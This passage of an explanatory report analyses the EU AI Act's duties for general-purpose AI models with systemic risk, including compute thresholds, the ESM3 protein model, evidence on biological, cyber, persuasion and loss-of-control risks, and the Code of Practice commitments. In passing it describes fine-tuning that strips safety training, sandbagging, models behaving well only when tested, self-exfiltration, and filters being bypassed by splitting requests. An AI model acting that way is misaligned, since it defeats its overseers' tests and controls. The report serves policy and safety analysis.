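To reach the limit in the first row, a company would have to train the 400-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion further tokens. Training it on 100 million tokens of the company's own documents would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, one 50,000th of the limit. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly a preparation for the future. It made the limit relative because training on the same additional data takes more computation for a larger model, so a fixed limit would have treated companies differently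 for making much the same change.

For models with systemic risk, the limit is lower when the modifier does not know the original figure. This gives the modifier a reason to ask the original provider for it, though the provider may regard it as a trade secret.

A company that modifies a model beyond the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model was classified as posing systemic risk, however, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks.

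The rule fits modifications that add broad capabilities better than those that remove safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Such a change can raise the risk considerably with almost no computation. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, since the limit is only indicative. But it justifies the limit partly by saying that the first provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. This implies that the first provider is responsible for foreseeing the effects of small ones, which is difficult when anyone can download the model.

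### Is computation a good measure?

Training computation has a practical advantage over most alternatives, because a company can calculate it before the model exists. It also combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. Officials can check it against records of chips and running time, without agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Because a large training run is expensive, most small companies and university groups fall below the threshold.

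A first objection to the compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, capabilities that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later.

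DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how a capable model can fall below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, yet in the company's own tests the model performed close to its best competitors.

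The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering a question. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and such models often do better with more time. That training counts towards the threshold, but two companies could run the same model, one allowing it a few seconds per problem and the other several hours, and the legal figure would be identical. Excluding a parent model's training similarly leaves out a source of capability, because a small model can learn a good deal from a large one's answers.

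The threshold can also cover too many models. It was chosen to identify the most advanced ones, but it now also includes models well behind them. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models it believed exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

The computation threshold creates only a presumption. Providers can rebut it for a model that doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a risky model that falls below the threshold. Rebuttal is the more dependable correction because a provider has a strong incentive to show that its model is harmless and holds the relevant evidence. The Commission must first notice a model and then justify designating it, probably after people have started using it. Computation is therefore a reasonable signal for deciding which models to examine first, but staying below the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe.

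The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy". Through its Joint Research Centre, it set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on how to categorise models, and it used their advice for the guidelines. It is also looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply easily, and may use benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Benchmarks measure capability more directly than computation does, but nobody can run them before training, and a developer could prepare a model for known tests or make it underperform on purpose, so they are more useful as a supplement to the threshold than as a replacement.

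Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the Commission's published text, as consolidated after the AI Omnibus. The article names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but they support changes in opposite directions. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have to rise to keep the number of companies covered small. Before changing the number, the Commission would have to decide whether it mainly wants to follow the leading models or to keep covering a certain level of danger.

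### A biological model outside the rules

Adjusting the threshold would not help with a model that isn't general-purpose. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine such a case in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3, developed by EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins instead of human language. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to design new proteins, for example for medicines, and test many variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

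Qureshi and colleagues worry that the same abilities could help someone develop a biological weapon. They divide such an attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that their judgements are subjective and have not been tested experimentally, and that their scheme combines obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access into one step. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. The evidence supports requiring a risk assessment more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of the risk.

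The Act gives some support for covering ESM3. Recital 110 includes help with biological weapons as an example of systemic risk, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider for designation. But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose AI model. Under its guidelines, such a model normally generates human language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 does none of these. The guidelines' examples of models outside the definition include models of weather or physical systems that perform only a narrow set of tasks.

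Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 is general within biology, since it can predict structures, generate sequences and identify functions with little retraining. They add that its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the one billion that legislators treated as a sign of generality. The Act doesn't specify whether versatility within one field is enough. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the language test can also qualify if it is exceptionally general.

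One of their figures looks wrong. They state that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens, which would put it well above the 10^23 test. The rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10^21, and EvolutionaryScale reported the higher figure for its largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The lower figure weakens the case where the concern is greatest, because anyone can download the small version. The larger versions are available only through an API, and EvolutionaryScale filters requests for safety.

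The present boundary also has a principled defence. The legislators wrote the chapter for models whose uses nobody can list in advance, whereas a protein model has a known field of use that specialised laws could address. If versatility within one field were enough, the chapter might extend to many scientific tools that pose little danger. But this defence holds only if those specialised laws exist. Qureshi and colleagues note that the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, don't currently list biological AI models and would in any case do little about misuse inside the Union.

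They propose four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could drop or loosen the language criterion in its guidelines.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

Qureshi and colleagues prefer combining the first two options, because the Commission could do both without new legislation. However, EvolutionaryScale could challenge the designation, and the Court of Justice might find that a model which handles only proteins does not perform a "wide range of distinct tasks". An amendment would avoid that uncertainty, but it would take much longer, and Parliament and the Council would have to decide which specialised models are dangerous enough to include.

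## The large-scale harms experts argue about

A provider that follows the Code of Practice must always assess four risks, whatever else it finds. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines them in an appendix:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm: a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by putting them within reach of people who could not have managed before.
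- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take important decisions.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Researchers have very different kinds of evidence for these risks. They can let a model attack a test network or argue with volunteers, but they cannot experiment with an epidemic or with a model that nobody can switch off.

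### Biological and other weapons

Much of the debate about CBRN harm concerns biology, because a single release of a contagious disease could affect millions of people. Producing a dangerous pathogen takes knowledge and manual skill that few people have. Experts worry that a model could enable more people to produce one by answering novices' questions at every stage, or could help a trained scientist cause greater harm.

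Frontier models already outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) examined whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

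Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but it also fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

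However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

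Even a factor of 1.4 could matter if many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%, and it rises to about 13% if AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4. The trial could not measure how many people would try.

The study may also have made the work too easy in some ways and too hard in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, as a real attacker would have to. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

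The trial is good evidence that chatbots had not turned beginners into competent virologists by mid-2025. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026 and none about trained scientists. The lack of evidence about trained scientists is a serious gap because the Code also covers models that increase the damage an attack could do, and someone with training is better able to recognise a model's mistakes and use its correct answers.

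### Cyberattacks

To take over an organisation's network, an attacker usually has to find a weakness, get in and move from one computer to the next. This takes skilled people days or weeks, which limits how many targets they can attack. A model that can do the whole job alone removes that limit, since an attacker can run many copies at once. The harm becomes large-scale if the copies disable many hospitals or power companies at the same time, or compromise a supplier whose software thousands of organisations use.

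The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this ability on simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten and became the first model to complete a second range.

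AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, and the next two leading models were well above the trend. The estimate depends on only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so its exact value is uncertain.

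The first two ranges were weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

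The ability was absent in one model and reliable in its successors, which also helps to show that this risk is specific to the most advanced models, as the Act's definition requires.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's many caveats. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A built-in Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services.

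Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets or human guidance could improve them (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

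It is also unclear whether better attacks lead to more damage overall, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances. Finding weaknesses early helps a software company that can issue a fix within days more than a hospital that runs old equipment and installs updates months late. Attackers may also get access to comparable models that have no working safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, the cyber abilities of openly downloadable models lagged the frontier by six to ten months. AISI found that this gap had since narrowed, but it does not know whether those models will match the most recent jumps as quickly.

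Some attackers already use AI. The Jakarta Post lists the European Commission among the recent targets of AI-assisted attacks, but does not say how much difference the AI made. Of the four named risks, cyber offence has the strongest experimental evidence. The main uncertainty is how well real organisations would cope.

### Manipulation

An AI model can hold millions of conversations at once, which no human persuader can do. If it is also more persuasive than people are, whoever controls it could shift opinion before an election or referendum, or target a few officials who have to make an important decision.

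*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each human group shifted opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and how much further the AI models shifted them.

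| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the subjects themselves, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

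The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. This is more worrying because an operator who doesn't care about the truth would lose little persuasive power.

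In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Most people can become slightly more favourable to a policy without changing how they vote, so a shift of 1.9 points on a scale of agreement does not mean that 1.9% of votes would change.

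The participants were also paid. A real campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot for a quarter of an hour, and then compete with everything else they read and hear. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that for mass persuasion, reach can matter more than how persuasive each message is. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that makes one, or someone who tampers with it, would already have an audience. Nobody has yet measured whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

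The study is stronger evidence of persuasive ability than of harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as involving a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour. The AI presented facts and arguments, and a person who changes their mind after hearing accurate ones has not been harmed. The study also does not establish that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026, consistently performed best, but the tests also included GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

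### Loss of control

People would lose control of a model on a large scale only if it pursued something its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The model would also have to be able to hide this or get around supervision, carry out long plans, and keep operating when people tried to stop it. Because many companies use the same model, the same fault could appear in all their systems at once. The Code also mentions models that improve themselves or build other models, since people might no longer understand what they were supervising.

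*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) broadly reviews the evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The EU, the UN, the OECD and 29 countries each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Experts' views on how likely such scenarios are "vary widely", according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. According to AI Governance Tracker's short digest, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems lack the abilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. The digest adds that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so tests before release may miss dangerous behaviour.

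Since that review appeared in February 2026, AI agents in several organisations' tests have done things their operators did not intend. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these incidents, which include sustained action against real people in AISI's own tests. They show that developers and testers do not fully foresee what capable agents will do. But AISI paused its tests and changed its security, which it could not have done after a real loss of control.

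Sceptics can point out that nobody has observed such a loss, and that the argument for it depends on a chain of uncertain assumptions. The models that took over the Zero Energy network did so because AISI had told them to, and a model that always follows legitimate instructions could be extremely capable without escaping control. Engineers might also correct faults as they appear, as they do with other technologies.

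But gradual correction works only if early failures are visible and limited. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a fault could go unnoticed until the model has much wider access. Those who worry most about loss of control would therefore expect few clear warnings before a disaster, while sceptics take the lack of clear cases as a sign that the danger is remote. Past experience cannot settle this disagreement, which is probably one reason experts' estimates differ so much.

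The evidence supports testing for the individual abilities and tendencies involved, such as whether a model conceals its actions or resists correction, and the Code takes this approach. The evidence doesn't support any particular probability. One of the Code's recitals invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess completely, and concludes that providers should consider where AI development is heading as well as what models can do now.

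### Harms outside the four

Discrimination can become a large-scale harm because many organisations use the same model. If 50 employers each screen applicants with their own flawed software, someone wrongly rejected by one program may pass the next. If all 50 programs run on the same biased model, they may all reject that person. No single employer would notice, because each sees only its own decisions, but the model's provider could test for the bias before release. The same argument applies to loans and housing.

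Concentration of power is a different kind of harm, and it can occur even when a model works as intended. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could cause it. Rich companies, parties or states might have better access to the most capable models than their rivals. Or everyone might have equal access, and power would pass to the few companies that build the models and decide which positions they will promote. They also describe the opposite possibility, in which cheap and capable AI helps small charities and local campaigners compete with better-funded opponents. It is too early to say which effect will be stronger. Assessing each provider separately also suits this harm poorly, because the harm depends on how the whole market develops and a dominant company has little reason to report its own influence as a danger.

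Public debate can suffer without anyone trying to manipulate it. Chatbots that answer political questions with long lists of claims, some of them false, could leave people confident and misinformed, because participants in the persuasion study were bad at recognising errors. People might equally end up better informed, since some models in the experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. This harm can arise without a strategy or anyone to blame, so it fits poorly under the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, and a provider that looked only at the four named risks could overlook it.

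### How providers must look for further risks

The Code does not let providers stop at the four named risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise reads it as requiring them to identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers do this in three steps:

1. The provider lists risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to democratic processes, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of people who did not consent. It also has to consider past incidents, similar models and relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel.
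2. It analyses the nature of each risk, using the criteria in the Act's definition, and its possible sources, which include a model's biases and its number of users.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic. For these, it must develop scenarios and carry out the same kinds of analysis as for the four named risks.

In practice, the second and third steps don't apply to the four named risks. A provider must assess its model for harmful manipulation even if older models are just as persuasive. But it may drop discrimination from its list on the ground that older models are just as biased, however many job applicants the bias affects. The provider makes this judgement itself, even though every risk it adds means more work and possibly a later release.

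MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised the second draft for this unequal treatment, because providers had to address cyber offence but only consider risks to fundamental rights. The final text describes the process in more detail but keeps the division. MediaLaws also objected that providers had wide discretion over when election interference was serious enough to count. This objection is weaker now that manipulation is one of the four risks providers must include, but they still set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

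The independent experts who led the drafting favoured a narrow scope. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. This scope follows the Act's definition closely and would keep providers from having to assess every harm a chatbot can do, but it would also exclude many of the harms that people already suffer.

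The AI Office can reduce the imbalance without changing the Code. If it published evidence that the newest models discriminate in ways older ones don't, or that people rely on them much more, providers would have to take it into account when compiling their lists. A provider that still left out discrimination would have to explain why the evidence did not apply to its model.

### Do extreme scenarios distract from present harms?

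Critics of the focus on catastrophes argue that attention, money and skilled staff are limited. A specialist who spends a month testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon cannot spend that month testing how it treats job applicants with foreign names. The victims of such a weapon are hypothetical, while the people harmed by discrimination already exist and often have little influence. Companies may also prefer to discuss distant dangers, which make their products sound powerful, rather than present harms that customers could sue them for. The Code gives this objection some support, because it guarantees an assessment of the four named risks and leaves the rest to the provider's judgement.

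The main reply is that the same duties address both kinds of harm. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, whose fields ranged from CBRN weapons and critical infrastructure to democratic processes and discrimination. Of 27 possible measures, three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. An incident register can record a biased credit decision as well as an attempted cyberattack, and an auditor given access to a model to check for one kind of harm can also check for the other.

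The survey recorded what experts believe would work, not what has worked. Its results also support the reply more for procedures than for tests. Once a company has an audit process, examining another risk is cheaper than starting from nothing, but an auditor who finds that a model doesn't help with weapons has learned nothing about whether it discriminates. Someone has to design and pay for a separate test for discrimination, and the auditor will run it only if that risk is on the provider's list.

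Like defenders of the Act's definition, defenders of the focus on extreme risks can point to other laws. Data protection and equality law cover many present harms, while few other laws require a developer to check whether its model could help someone attack a power grid. This division is sensible, but the AI Act's own rules on recruitment and credit scoring do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a provider's own assessment may be one of the few checks under the Act on bias in a model that many employers use.

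The two groups of harms also overlap more than it appears from the dispute. Cyberattacks already disrupt public services and could become catastrophic, and a model's ability to persuade could be used to defraud one pensioner or to influence an election. Dropping the extreme risks would free some resources, but it would also remove the assessments that are hardest to replace with other legal requirements. The objection is more convincing as a reason for the AI Office to check how providers decide which risks to leave off their lists.

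## What a provider must do under the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk four duties. Its wording, in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, is much more general than the Code. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
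- assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where relevant to national authorities, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties come on top of those of every GPAI provider, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

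Article 55 does not specify how much testing is required, how much risk is acceptable or how many days count as undue delay. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would normally specify these details, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, none is expected before August 2027. Until then, providers can rely on the Code, whose Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments.

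Following the Code does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. According to the text the European Commission published, it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could in principle keep all ten commitments and still breach the Act.

### From the framework to an estimate of the risk

Commitment 1 requires a provider to write a Safety and Security Framework, its internal rules for managing systemic risk. The provider must finalise the framework within four weeks after it notifies the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. Since a provider may have to notify before training starts, the framework can be due before the model exists. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

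The provider must review the framework at least once a year after release, and earlier if, for example, a serious incident suggests that it no longer works. The review must cover any times the provider broke its own rules, and why.

Under Commitment 2, the provider lists the four named risks and any others it considers systemic, with scenarios for each, such as a criminal group using the model to shut down a regional electricity company.

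Under Commitment 3, the provider then analyses each risk. It collects general evidence (such as records of past attacks), tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be given as ranges, in percentages and euros, or only as a word such as "moderate".

Weak testing would make a dangerous model look safe, so testers must draw out at least as much capability as a likely attacker could, for instance by giving the model tools, more computing time or further training. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. The edition of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also provides for testers to use, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards.

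A provider must also have its model tested by outside evaluators who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. It may go without them in two cases. The first is when it cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it already understands.

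External evaluation continues after release, when the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

The provider must also monitor how the model behaves in practice. In July 2026, the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how data on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

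### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 requires a provider to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For each of the four named risks, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels of a dangerous ability. At least one tier must be above what the model can do now, so that the provider has a plan for a more dangerous model before building one. The framework sets out the safeguards for each tier. For other systemic risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

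The provider must add a safety margin when it compares test results with the tiers. The margin allows for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed something, or that people will get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

The provider must also forecast in its framework when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions. This gives officials some warning and makes it harder for the provider to claim later that an ability took it by surprise.

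A provider may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the provider may have to withdraw it.

### Safeguards against misuse and theft

The Code distinguishes safety measures, which affect what a model does for its users, from security measures, which keep others from stealing the model or tampering with it. Under Commitment 5, a provider can filter training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or at first give access only to approved customers. The measures must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. They must also suit how the provider releases the model, because a filter on the provider's servers does not affect downloaded copies.

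Under Commitment 6, the provider must name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include company insiders and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. Foreign intelligence services, which can have far greater resources, fall only under "other expected threat actors", so the provider has to decide whether to expect them.

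The required protections include encryption, background checks on staff, a register of every copy of the model's parameters, and regular attempts by specialists to break in. The Code also treats the model as a possible insider threat, so providers must isolate it to stop it from copying its own parameters to another computer.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The commitment also ends when the provider publishes the model's parameters.

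### The report to the AI Office

Commitment 7 requires the provider to give the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are and what would change that judgment. The report also contains the test results, a description of how testers obtained and scored them, any reports by outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Officials can use the samples to check whether a low score is due to a lack of ability or to something else, such as a software fault.

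The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends the main justification at once. The provider must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models. If it makes a major change to a model, it must do a new assessment before customers get the changed version.

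This procedure does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. Officials may receive the report on the day the model is released, so the provider's own decision is the last check before then.

### An invented model, step by step

Suppose a company called Velda has developed a model, V3, and is assessing it for cyber offence. Like AISI, Velda measures the longest attack, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Its framework has three tiers:

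| Tier | Length of attack | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 8 hours | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | 8 to under 40 hours | Also filters, and advanced security functions for approved customers only |
| 3 | 40 hours or more | No general release, access only for approved defenders |

Velda's own testers find that V3 can carry out five-hour attacks. Outside evaluators, who have built better tools for it, reach six hours. Velda doubles the higher figure as a safety margin, because customers may find still better tools after release. The result is 12 hours, which puts V3 in tier 2, although the test results alone would not.

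At this stage, V3's only safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. The risk is therefore unacceptable under Velda's rules, and Velda has to delay the release. It adds filters and hires specialists to try to get past them. They succeed in 24 of 200 attempts, mostly by splitting an attack into steps that look harmless. Velda then changes the filters to examine whole conversations, and the specialists' success rate falls to 2 in 200.

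That still leaves a 1% chance of getting through per attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Velda therefore also suspends accounts after a few blocked requests. It repeats the assessment, judges the remaining risk acceptable and offers V3 through an API, but not as a download.

Velda reports the two test results in its Model Report, along with its reason for doubling the higher one, the evaluators' findings and the tests of the filters. It also states that its justification would fail if anyone got V3 to complete 20-hour attacks, because the margin would then put the model in tier 3.

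Velda also has to forecast when it will reach tier 3. The length of attacks has to double log₂(40/12) ≈ 1.74 times to get from 12 hours to 40. At AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, this would take about eight months. It would take about five if the doubling time were three months, so Velda gives a range of five to eight months.

### Who answers for risk inside the company

If the manager who will be blamed for a late release also decides whether the model is safe, safety is likely to lose. Commitment 8 therefore divides the work into four responsibilities. The Code doesn't prescribe one structure for every company, but a provider that adopts the following one, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly:

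- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- Ownership: the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- Support and monitoring: another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with the assessments and checks them. This person may not also run research or product development.
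- Assurance: internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, tell the board whether the system works.

At Velda, the head of product would be responsible for managing the risk from V3, and the chief risk officer could object if a safety margin seemed too small. The auditors would later check whether the company had considered any such objection.

The people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The provider must promote a healthy risk culture, and one of the Code's examples is informing workers every year about whistleblower protection. The experts who led the drafting thought existing legal protection was too limited and recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for disclosures about AI.

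The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, is a study of how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. It uses a legal analysis of the commitment's wording, context and purpose, together with established practice in other safety-critical industries, to derive priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities.

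The uncertainty probably arises partly because the Code separates the executive and supervisory functions of a company's management. In some countries, two boards divide these functions, while elsewhere a single board performs both and may include the chief executive. A checklist can help a company with a single board find someone independent enough to oversee its executives, but it is less useful for judging whether that person would stop a profitable release.

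### Reporting incidents and keeping records

Commitment 9 replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines in days. They apply when a model's involvement led to the harm directly or indirectly, or when the provider suspects this with reasonable likelihood:

| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
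| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. If Velda learned on 1 March that an intruder had used V3 to break into a hospital supplier, its report would be due by 6 March. If the attack had also irreversibly disrupted critical hospital services, the deadline would be 3 March. Providers have more time to report a death than a power cut, presumably because infrastructure failures and cyberattacks can spread within hours.

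The initial report describes the harm, the events that led to it and the provider's response. The provider updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then has 60 days to send a final report that analyses the causes. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

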